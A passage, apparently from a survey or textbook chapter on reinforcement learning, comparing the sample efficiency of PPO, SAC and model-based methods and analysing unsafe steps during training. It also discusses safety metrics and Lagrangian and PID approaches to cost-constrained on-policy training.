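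Tu and Recht then compared two ways of learning the controller from $N$ episodes of $T$ steps. The model-based method takes random actions, fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares and calculates $K$ from them. The model-free method is REINFORCE, with one update per episode. They chose systems in which actions add nothing to the cost and can cancel all the predictable movement of the state, because policy gradients are certain to reach the optimum in such systems. The table shows how far each method's cost exceeds the minimum after many episodes, ignoring constant factors.

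| Method | Excess cost | Episodes needed, relative to model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | at most $nd/N$ | 1 |
| REINFORCE, no useful baseline | at least $T^2 n^3 d/N$ | $T^2 n^2$ |
| REINFORCE, exact value baseline | at least $T n^2 d/N$ | $Tn$ |
| REINFORCE, exact advantages | at least $n d^2/N$ | $d$ |

The last column omits constants, so it shows only how the gap grows. Doubling both the episode length and the number of state variables multiplies the gap by 16 without a baseline and by 4 with an exact value baseline. With exact advantages, the gap depends only on the number of action variables. This case favors REINFORCE, since a real agent must estimate advantages from the same limited data.

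The model-based method does well because it learns from how all $n$ state variables respond to each action, whereas REINFORCE learns only from the noisy total cost that follows. Tu and Recht also prove that no method using linear controllers of this kind can beat $nd/N$ by more than a constant factor on these systems, so the model-based method wastes very little of its data.

The result holds in the limit of very many episodes and assumes a linear system, so the fitted model has exactly the right form. A robot's foot striking the floor is not linear, and a model of the wrong form stays wrong however much data it is fitted to. REINFORCE also both lacks a model and uses each episode only once, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The LSTD result suggests that a method without a model needs more data even when it uses all the data it has.

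### How many updates a policy gradient needs

Noisy gradient estimates slow learning, but even an agent with exact gradients, which would require unlimited data for each update, may need a great many updates.

The clearest bounds apply to problems with a finite list of states and actions, where the policy stores a separate logit for each action in each state and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, review several. One, which Agarwal and colleagues proved, concerns the natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient to account for how much each change in the logits alters the action probabilities. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value after a number of updates of order

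$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 100,000, again leaving out constants. The bound doesn't grow with the number of states, but it counts updates rather than interactions, and it assumes exact gradients and a table of logits instead of a neural network.

For the plain softmax policy gradient, without the rescaling, Li and colleagues prove a very different result. They construct problems with at most three actions per state on which the method needs at least

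$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring its average shortfall in value down to 0.07. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The result holds for $\gamma$ above 0.96, sufficiently many states and a sufficiently small learning rate. The agent has exact gradients, starts by choosing its actions uniformly and is equally likely to begin in any state, so neither noise nor a bad starting point explains the delay.

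The problem is a chain of states in which the right action in one state increases the return only after the policy has learned to act well in others. Until then the action looks worse than the other actions, so the updates make it less likely. The policy recovers slowly because the gradient for a rare action is tiny, as in the lever task, where it was $p(1-p)$. The number of updates needed to learn each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number needed for the main state two places before it. If one state needed 1,000 updates, the main states two, four and six places later would need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

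The chain is contrived, and the natural policy gradient avoids the problem. Li and colleagues note that PPO and TRPO build on the natural gradient, and they think their result partly explains why those methods work better in practice. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how long PPO will take on a robot, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Measured gaps on control tasks

The most direct way to compare methods is to count the steps each needs to reach a fixed score. In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) trained both algorithms to control a simulated spacecraft with two arms, which had to reach separate targets without colliding. SAC reached an 80 percent success rate in all five of its runs, after a median of 1.6 million steps. PPO did not reach 80 percent in any run within 4 million steps. Its mean success rate was 7.4 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for SAC.

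By these figures, PPO would have needed at least 2.5 times SAC's median number of steps, and it might never have succeeded. The agent received reward for approaching the target, and PPO tended to stay nearby collecting that reward instead of completing the task. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu suggest that SAC got past this behavior because its replay buffer let it learn repeatedly from its rare early successes, whereas PPO discarded each one after a single round of updates. Discarding data can therefore affect what an agent learns as well as how quickly.

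*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks, with six runs each. TD-MPC2 is a world-model method that plans its actions with a learned model of the dynamics. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer steps than PPO, although all three ended with similar returns on some tasks.

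Researchers also expect a large gap when they decide how long to train each method. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, reports results for PPO after 60 to 100 million steps and for SAC after 5 million. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO for four times as many steps as FlashSAC, a new version of SAC: 200 million against 50 million on tasks that ran in fast parallel simulators, and 4 million against 1 million on slower ones. In the fast simulators, the two methods performed about equally well on tasks with few moving parts, such as a gripper or a four-legged robot. On dexterous hands and humanoids, FlashSAC did much better with a quarter of the data.

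The gap therefore seems to widen with the number of joints, much as it grows with dimension in the linear problem. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coverage. On a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, a million steps from FlashSAC's replay buffer contained a much wider range of positions and finger movements than a million steps from its final policy alone. An on-policy method would have to collect far more data to cover the same range.

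The ranking varies by task. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) compares a newer policy-optimization method, AA-PDA, with off-policy methods at equal numbers of steps. On HalfCheetah, SAC's average return was 11,892, more than twice AA-PDA's 5,175. On Walker2d, AA-PDA was ahead by 4,367 to 3,864, though the margins of error overlap. In *M3PO* (2025), PPO scored about 580 after a million steps, ahead of both SAC and the world-model method DreamerV3, which scored about 490. The paper's own method, M3PO, combines planning in a learned model with on-policy updates and had the best score, close to 800.

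PPO needs a lot of data partly because of how it estimates gradients, not only because it discards old data. It tries actions and makes the better ones more likely. An alternative is to train a network to predict the return of any action, then calculate which small change to the action would raise the prediction. SAC does this with old data. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) did it with only fresh data in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, and report better sample efficiency than existing on-policy methods on two standard sets of tasks. *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses gradients calculated through the simulator's dynamics. On two simulated robots, standard PPO still earned less reward than this method after ten times as many steps. An on-policy method can therefore need much less data than PPO, although the last method requires a simulator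 that can supply the gradients.

### Why PPO remains popular

A method that needs few steps is of little use if it often fails to learn. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a quick comparison of PPO and SAC for controlling an industrial compressed-air system. PPO learned rapidly, while SAC did not converge reliably even after some tuning, so the researchers used PPO for the rest of the project. They suggest that the abrupt switching of the compressors and the penalties in the reward made SAC's training noisier.

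*Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026) reports a similar experience with scheduling solar panel cleaning. SAC's rewards were sometimes high during training but then fell sharply, and its best results were below PPO's in every test case. The researchers tuned SAC with an automatic search but acknowledge that it may have missed the best settings. Neither study proves that SAC was unsuitable, but an engineer with a deadline may reasonably prefer the method that worked with little tuning. PPO can fail too, as it did in the spacecraft experiment.

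PPO also works well with parallel simulation. A modern graphics processor can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once, all controlled by the same policy. Each copy adds a short stretch of experience to the batch, so PPO quickly gets a lot of fresh data. In experiments by Hamed and colleagues, PPO collected data from 2,048 copies and often reached high returns in less time than SAC or TD-MPC2, despite using more steps. However, SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their usual configuration with a single copy, so the result shows the benefit of parallel simulation more than any advantage of PPO's learning rule.

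Kim and colleagues gave their off-policy method, FlashSAC, the same kind of hardware advantage. They trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, in 4,096 parallel simulations on one graphics processor, then ran the resulting policy on the physical robot without further training. FlashSAC learned to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes and to climb stairs in about 4 hours, while PPO took about 3 hours and nearly 20 hours. The algorithms may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods needed different reward weights. For example, PPO had a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early, while FlashSAC had only a small bonus for each step without such a failure. Still, PPO's advantage in training time appears to depend on which method it is compared with and how well that method uses parallel simulation.

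The G1's policy chooses 50 actions per second. At that rate, one real robot would have to move continuously for 46 days to complete the 200 million steps that PPO received on the fast benchmark tasks, and for nearly 12 days to complete FlashSAC's 50 million. Split among 4,096 simulated robots, 200 million steps is about 16 minutes of movement each. Even the million steps common in smaller benchmarks would take a real robot 5.6 hours, not counting time spent picking it up after falls.

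### What simulation can and cannot replace

Accidents in a simulator injure no one, so the only drawback of PPO's need for data there is the cost of computing. This argument holds when the simulator is accurate enough, which includes some difficult problems, as the humanoid that climbed real stairs shows. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) credits policies transferred from simulation with several of the field's recent real-world breakthroughs, after a period when success in games and simulators had been hard to repeat elsewhere.

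The argument is weaker when the simulator is inaccurate. A policy can learn to rely on a simulated floor with slightly too much grip or a motor that responds slightly too fast. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies such properties during training so that the policy has to work across a range of values. Hamed and colleagues tested how well this works by training policies with different amounts of variation and then changing the simulated robots' mass, friction, motor strength and other properties. In their harder test, masses were 15 to 30 percent above or below normal.

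Randomizing the simulator often helped, and it did not consistently favor PPO, SAC or TD-MPC2. However, training on ranges wide enough to include the harder test conditions did not consistently beat training on narrower ranges that left out some or all of them. A wider range prepares the policy for more conditions, but it also makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each one. Heavy randomization alone therefore can't make up for an uncertain simulator.

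The test was also easier than transfer to a real robot, because Hamed and colleagues changed only the values of known properties inside the same simulator and tested only the best training run of each method. A real robot may have a loose cable, a worn joint or a type of floor that the simulator can't represent. When a transferred policy performs badly for such reasons, engineers can improve the simulator and start again, or let the robot continue learning in the real world, where the number of steps matters again.

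Simulated steps can also require a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues note that complicated contacts between objects take more computation to simulate, and that larger policy networks take longer to choose each action. Camera images add more computation because the computer has to render what the robot sees. PPO's need for fresh data is easiest to tolerate on simpler robots that already have fast simulators.

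An accurate simulator may also remove much of the need for reinforcement learning. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated environments and had it write control programs. The programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on a range of tasks, with far fewer interactions and in some cases no trial and error. The agent could do this because the code specifies exactly how the environment responds to each action. Real buildings and roads have no such code, so an agent has to learn at least some of this information by acting.

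Systems that involve people are especially difficult to simulate. Suppose a delivery robot has to learn to move through a crowded hospital corridor. Engineers can write down the physics of its wheels, but they have no comparable formula for whether a nurse will step aside, stop or walk faster. They could fit a model to recordings of people in the corridor, but as the robot learns, it will try movements that nobody in the recordings had to react to, and people may change their habits as they get used to it. Training for millions of steps against such a model also gives the policy many chances to exploit the model's errors, such as a simulated pedestrian who always gives way.

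## How slow learning adds up to unsafe actions

On a real machine, an agent that needs ten times as many steps has ten times as many chances to do damage before it learns its task. The harm depends on how quickly the agent becomes safer, how safe it eventually gets, and whether it can recover from its mistakes.

### Adding up the risk

Let $p_t$ be the probability that step $t$ of training is unsafe. Over a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is

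$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t .$$

The expected number of unsafe actions is the sum of the probabilities of an unsafe action at each step, even if the steps aren't independent. For example, a robot that has entered a hazard will probably still be in it on the next step.

Suppose that the probability starts 5 percentage points above a final level $f$, the floor, and that this excess decays exponentially:

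$$p_t = f + 0.05\,e^{-t/N}.$$

The time constant $N$ measures how slowly the agent learns. After $N$ steps the excess is down to 1.8 points, and after $3N$ steps to a quarter of a point. If training lasts for several time constants, the sum is approximately

$$H \approx fT + 0.05N .$$

The term $0.05N$ is the number of unsafe steps taken during the learning phase, which is 50,000 if $N$ is 1 million and 500 if $N$ is 10,000.

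The term $fT$ doesn't depend on how fast the agent learns. The Car robot's limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 allows a floor of 2.5 percent, which adds 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps. The slow learner then takes 300,000 unsafe steps and the fast one 250,500, so learning 100 times faster prevents only about a sixth of them. The fast learner could stop training after 100,000 steps, having taken only 3,000 unsafe steps. But once the robot starts work, the final policy still enters hazards 2.5 percent of the time, and lowering that rate would require a safer final policy.

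Real agents may not follow the assumed exponential curve. A robot that can barely move may seldom reach a hazard, then become more dangerous as it learns to drive, and only later learn to avoid hazards. The sum still applies, but an agent that learns to collect reward quickly may reach the dangerous stage sooner. A factor of 100 is also optimistic. If an off-policy method needs a quarter as many steps as PPO, the number of unsafe steps in the learning phase falls from 50,000 to 12,500.

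### Disasters that can happen only once

An expected total is a reasonable way to count scratches and near misses. For an accident that kills someone or destroys the robot, what matters is the chance that it ever happens. If the probability is $q$ on every step, the chance of completing $T$ steps without a disaster is

$$(1-q)^T \approx e^{-qT}.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, an agent has about a 90 percent chance of finishing its training when that takes 100,000 steps, but only about a 0.005 percent chance when it takes 10 million.

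If the risk changes during training, the exponent becomes the sum of the risks at each step. Suppose the risk starts at one in a million per step and decays toward zero with a time constant of $N$ steps. An agent with $N$ = 1 million has a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster altogether, and an agent with $N$ = 10,000 has a 99 percent chance.

To have a 99 percent chance of surviving 10 million steps, an agent must keep its average risk to about one in a billion per step. If the risk is constant, confirming by observation alone that it is this low, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 3 billion steps without a disaster. A robot that chooses 50 actions per second would have to move continuously for nearly two years to take that many steps.

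### Why the agent needs violations to learn from

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Policy-gradient methods have this problem because they average the gradient over steps the agent has taken. If no step in a batch enters a hazard, every recorded cost is 0 and the batch contains no evidence that hazards are bad.

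An on-policy agent can also lose this evidence. Suppose the Car improves until it enters a hazard only once in 100,000 steps on average. If these entries are independent, about 74 percent of its 30,000-step batches contain none. For 95 percent of batches to contain at least one, the Car would have to enter hazards about three times per batch on average, or about 1,000 times over the whole run. The network's weights retain some of what the agent learned from earlier batches, but every update changes them.

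Saunders and colleagues found such forgetting in the Atari game Pong. They treated moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, and penalized it by more than the agent could win in a game. An agent trained with A3C, an on-policy method, learned to avoid the zone most of the time but never stopped entering it completely.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained agent still attempted the catastrophe while a separate program blocked it. The agent made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes while it was still learning, and 3 when they switched learning off. Random action choice was not the main cause, because an agent that always took its most probable action made 79 attempts per 1,000 episodes while learning and none with learning off. Even after the agent mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving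 between one in a billion and three in ten. They conclude that the network forgot the danger once it stopped encountering it, and had to cause the catastrophe again to relearn.

Replay buffers delay this problem but don't remove it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which learn action values from stored steps. Once old disasters drop out of the buffer, nothing discourages the agent from repeating them. Even if the buffer kept every step, disasters would eventually make up such a small share of it that the network could forget them.

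Their remedy is to store dangerous states separately and train a second network to predict disasters, using equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. The agent then receives a penalty of up to $\lambda$ for approaching predicted danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time in dangerous states, an accurate penalty lowers the average reward by no more than $\lambda\epsilon$. The agent still has to experience some disasters to fill the store, so the method mainly prevents repeated disasters.

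Ray and colleagues think model-free methods without replay buffers are fundamentally limited for this reason, and see more promise in methods with a memory or a model. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model might recognize a catastrophic action without ever trying it, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has been exposed to yet.

### The safety paradox

As an agent gets better at avoiding danger, it collects fewer examples of danger to learn from. Its estimate of danger can then become less accurate, and a policy trained on a bad estimate can become unsafe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. By contrast, an agent that gets better at earning reward collects more examples of success, which help it improve further.

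Saunders and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained a classifier to recognize the catastrophe in Pong. The classifier needed about 120 examples of the catastrophe. An untrained agent produced one every 166 observations, so a person could label enough data in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it produced one every 100,000 or so, and the labeling would have taken 110 days. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the same difficulty for self-driving cars, where safety-critical events are too rare for deep learning to learn from easily.

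Yang and colleagues give the paradox a mathematical form. Let $M$ be the number of steps until the policy's first violation, starting from state $x$. Their estimate of danger is

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{M}\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value in their experiments, $F$ is 1 if the state is already unsafe, 0.74 if a violation is certain to come in 10 steps, 0.05 if it will come in 100, and 0 if it will never come. The agent can estimate $F(x)$ by running $n$ episodes from $x$ and averaging $\gamma^M$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $M$, the first theorem states that the expected error, as a fraction of the true value, is at most

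$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} .$$

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\mu$ is larger. Under the conditions in the second theorem, $\sigma$ is also larger, and the bound rises.

This doesn't prove that the error itself rises. The bound is loose, because its second term stays the same however many episodes the agent runs, whereas the average of independent episodes converges to the true value. A random walk, which Yang and colleagues also use as an illustration, allows an exact check. Suppose that a robot is $L = 10$ steps from a hazard, and that each step takes it one place closer with probability $p$ and one place farther away otherwise. Then

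$$\mu = \frac{L}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{4p(1-p)\,L}{(2p-1)^3}.$$

(Yang and colleagues have $L^2$ in the variance. It should be $L$, since the variances of independent stages add. The variance still rises as $p$ falls toward one half.) The table compares the bound with the standard error of the estimate for 100 episodes, both as percentages of the true value.

| Chance of stepping toward the hazard | Mean steps to violation | Bound on error | Standard error |
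|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 13% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 521% | 6.1% |

As the policy becomes safer, the error grows by a factor of 8, while the bound grows by a factor of nearly 300. The error would grow faster with a fixed budget of steps, because the safest of these policies takes four times as long as the least safe to produce each violation. In 1,250 steps, the policy produces about 100 violations at $p = 0.9$ but about 25 at $p = 0.6$, which doubles the standard error to 12 percent.

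The second theorem also covers less than the name "safety paradox" suggests. It applies only to states from which both policies eventually commit a violation, and in which each has at least a 50% chance of moving closer to one. It therefore compares policies that approach violations at different speeds, and leaves out states from which a good policy would never commit one.

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to break the safety constraint on purpose. Training works as follows:

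1. The main policy collects data as usual, and the program tracks how often its actions appear safe in the long run.
2. When that share exceeds 95 percent, the second policy takes over half of the data collection and steers into hazards. A limit on the KL divergence keeps its behavior close to the main policy's.
3. Importance ratios correct for the difference between the two policies, and both learn from the combined data. The total number of steps is no larger than for other methods.

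Yang and colleagues built FDPI on SAC and tested it on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs of 2 million steps each. By the end of training, violations made up less than 1 percent of the replay buffer on nearly all tasks without the second policy, and were about ten times as common on most tasks with it. On a goal task with a simple robot called Point, adding the second policy reduced the average number of unsafe steps per episode late in training from 0.61 to 0.09, with almost the same return. On a task where the robot pushes a box, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the runs varied too widely for this to mean much.

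A test on eight tasks more directly supports the idea that violations are useful data. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 percent, so that the second policy acted more often, reduced the average cost (as a fraction of PPO's) from 0.003 to 0.001. Raising it to 98 percent increased the cost to 0.007. At 50 percent the cost rose to 0.020, possibly because too much of the data then came from the wrong policy.

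FDPI thus makes the deployed policy safer by making training more dangerous. Yang and colleagues say they designed it for simulators, and that collecting more violations is the only way to break the paradox. The second claim seems too strong, because Lipton's separate store gets more use out of old violations, and a model or prior knowledge could supply information about dangers the agent has never encountered.

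### How to score a training run

Researchers can compare the safety of whole training runs using several measures, which can rank the same runs differently. Total cost is the sum of all costs during training. The cost rate is this sum divided by the number of steps. Cost above the limit counts only the amount by which episodes or policies exceed the limit. A fourth measure is the length of the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps.

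Four hypothetical runs of the Car, with the same episode length and cost limit as before, show the differences.

| Training run | Total cost | Cost rate | Cost above the limit | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 episodes, each with 25 separate unsafe steps | 25,000 | 2.5% | 0 | 1 |
| B: 1,000 episodes, each with 25 unsafe steps in a row | 25,000 | 2.5% | 0 | 25 |
| C: 500 episodes with 50 separate unsafe steps, then 500 with none | 25,000 | 2.5% | 12,500 | 1 |
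| D: the same as C, then 1,000 more episodes with none | 25,000 | 1.25% | 12,500 | 1 |

Runs A and C have the same cost rate, but every episode of A stays within the limit, while half of C's episodes are at twice the limit. Runs A and B differ only in the last column, but if the hazard is a hot surface, B may burn out a motor while A does no harm.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, though they acknowledge that the choice is debatable. They argue that it corresponds directly to how many unsafe events occurred and allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They prefer to count every cost, including costs within the limit, because an unsafe step usually carries the same risk whether or not the policy has reached the limit. They accept that the rate can hide large swings between safe and unsafe policies, and that a much longer run can average away early harm, as in run D.

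The second weakness matters a great deal when methods need different amounts of data. If one method trains for 1 million steps and another for 10 million, both with a cost rate of 3 percent, the first takes 30,000 unsafe steps and the second 300,000. Dividing by the number of steps hides the extra harm caused by slow learning. It would be fairer to compare the total cost each method incurs before it reaches a given level of performance.

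*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* introduced the measure based on unbroken runs, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, EMCC divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. It then averages the worst episode's value from each round of data collection, separately for the beginning, middle and end of training. The researchers, at the University of Freiburg, averaged only the worst 10 percent of rounds to focus on the most dangerous behavior.

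One comparison tested several algorithms on a task in which an agent tries to approach the center of a forbidden circle. On the hardest version, the on-policy method CPO and the off-policy method WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC, which measures unbroken runs of unsafe steps, was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or about 10 and 25 steps in a 50-step episode. If anything, the measure put CPO at a disadvantage, because CPO collected ten episodes per round to WCSAC's one and so had more chances of a bad episode.

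But CPO's final policy was less safe, averaging 8.28 unsafe steps per episode, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01. An agent that ignores the constraint can also score well on EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy method, learned to take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden area. It had the lowest EMCC late in training, 0.19, although its final policy spent 9 steps per episode in the area. The Freiburg researchers therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of expected cost.

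*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds measures of how often the policy breaks the limit, how quickly it returns to safety, and how much reward it keeps as it recovers. These would show swings that the cost rate doesn't show, but the frequency of violations doesn't distinguish slight violations from severe ones.

### Can a faster learner do more harm?

A method that needs fewer samples may still do as much harm or more, because it may explore more aggressively and make each step more dangerous. The small updates of an on-policy method may keep the robot close to behavior that has been safe so far.

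If the excess risk starts at $a$, the exposure sum is about $aN$ unsafe steps over the learning phase. By this count, an agent that learns four times as fast does more harm only if it is bold enough to start with more than four times the excess risk, for example above 20 percent where the slow learner starts at 5 percent. An agent that learns 100 times as fast can't do more harm than that slow learner. Even if it starts out unsafe on every step, it adds at most about 10,000 unsafe steps, against 50,000 for the slow learner. The objection is therefore strongest when the difference in speed is modest, as is common in experiments, or when one bold action can do more harm than many timid ones.

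The Freiburg study gives the objection some support. It found lower cost rates for on-policy CPO than for SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method that adds an adjustable cost penalty to SAC. Both trained for 10 million steps on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each.

| Task | CPO: cost rate | CPO: return | SAC-Lagrangian: cost rate | SAC-Lagrangian: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.05 | 35.5 | 0.33 | 57.5 |
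| Goal | 0.01 | −0.4 | 0.06 | 25.7 |
| Hopper | 0.12 | 531 | 0.72 | 1,218 |

CPO had hardly learned anything on the Goal task, so its low cost there is weak evidence in its favor. The Circle task is better evidence, because CPO earned a substantial return there and its final policy stayed within the limit. But SAC-Lagrangian's final policies were far above the limit on all three tasks, so much of its cost came from a high level that persisted through training rather than from bold exploration early on. That high level isn't inherent in the method. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, with a limit of zero and different settings, SAC-Lagrangian averaged only 0.09 unsafe steps per episode late in training on the Point robot's goal task.

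There is also some evidence that careful updates reduce violations. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO and a new policy-gradient method, RL-SGF, stayed safe while learning to move among obstacles, whereas a method that adjusts its cost penalty during training significantly violated the constraint. RL-SGF violated it less than 0.4 percent of the time, even with only 10 episodes per estimate. The way a method handles the constraint can therefore matter as much for safety as the amount of data it needs.

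A method can also reduce safety violations while needing less data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) presents a model-based algorithm that compared well with model-free methods for safe exploration, both in the amount of data needed and in the trade-off between performance and total violations. The algorithm also uses its model to predict violations a few steps ahead and avoid them, so its safety advantage can't be credited to faster learning alone.

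## On-policy training with safety constraints

Most on-policy algorithms with a cost limit use one of two designs. The Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the penalty during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps reward and cost separate and chooses each update so that the next policy's predicted cost stays within the limit. Both must estimate cost from fresh episodes, so neither by itself reduces the data the agent needs.

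### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method searches during training for the right penalty, which a designer can't calculate in advance. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost per episode and $d$ the cost limit. The agent tries to maximize

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. After every batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

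$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The constant $K_I$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. If a batch averages 60 unsafe steps per episode and the limit is 25, a $K_I$ of 0.01 raises $\lambda$ by 0.35. The multiplier falls when the average is below the limit, but never below zero, and stays the same when the average equals the limit.

PPO needs few changes to work this way. PPO-Lagrangian trains a second critic to predict cost, calculates a cost advantage $\hat A_C$ alongside the reward advantage $\hat A_R$, and combines the two, often as

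$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A_R - \lambda \hat A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large penalty from making the updates too large. The rest of PPO stays the same, and this simplicity is much of the method's appeal.

### Why the cost oscillates

The Lagrange multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, so it responds late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that control engineers call this update rule integral control, and that it tends to overshoot.

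A simplified version of the Car robot's training shows how the overshoot arises. Suppose learning to collect reward raises the cost by 1 unsafe step per episode at each update, and each unit of $\lambda$ lowers it by 1. The cost is then steady when $\lambda = 1$. Training begins with $\lambda = 0$, a cost at the limit of 25, and $K_I = 0.01$. The last column of the table adds a correction, explained in the next part, that reacts to the current cost.

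| Update | Cost | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Cost with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.0 | 25 |
| 16 | 35 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 31 | 25 | 2.0 | 26 |
| 47 | 15 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 63 | 25 | 0.0 | 25 |

The cost keeps rising until the multiplier reaches 1, by which time the cost is 10 steps above the limit. The multiplier keeps growing as the cost falls, because the cost is still too high. When the cost returns to the limit of 25, the multiplier is at its peak, twice what it should be, and pushes the cost down to 15. The multiplier then shrinks to zero and the cycle starts again. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues observed the same pattern in training runs with a simulated four-legged robot.

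In this example the oscillation never dies out. Real training usually has some damping, for instance because each additional risk adds less reward. But some violation is unavoidable if the multiplier starts too low. The multiplier rises from zero to the required value, $\lambda^*$, only after the excess cost summed over updates reaches $\lambda^*/K_I$. Here that sum is 100 unsafe steps per episode. With 30 episodes per update, the robot takes 3,000 unsafe steps above the limit before the penalty is high enough.

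Starting with a high multiplier avoids this, but Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that an initial value of 1,000 could greatly reduce the return. A high initial value also may not protect the agent later, because the penalty needed can change. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run at around the 350th update. It then overshot the limit sharply, because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough to offset the new reward from running.

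Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. This lengthens the delay, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore warns against treating the method as a substitute for a safety filter and says that physical systems often need further safeguards.

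### Damping the swings with PID control

Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy from control engineering, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It sets the multiplier from three quantities instead of one:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

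The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit and withdraws it as soon as cost comes back. The Car example has a simple approximation that shows the effect. If $e$ is the excess cost and dots stand for rates of change over updates, then

$$\ddot e + K_P\,\dot e + K_I\, e = 0 .$$

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, where $K_I$ is the spring's stiffness and $K_P$ is friction. Without friction, the weight bounces forever. With $K_P = 0.2$, as in the last column of the table, the cost peaks just below 29 and settles at the limit without dropping below it.

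Over the Car's 333 updates, the oscillating run takes about 34,000 unsafe steps above the limit, and the damped run 3,000. Yet both runs have a cost rate of about 2.5 percent, because the oscillating run spends as much time below the limit as above it. Stooke and colleagues therefore measured safety during training by each run's total cost above the limit, estimated from the training episodes.

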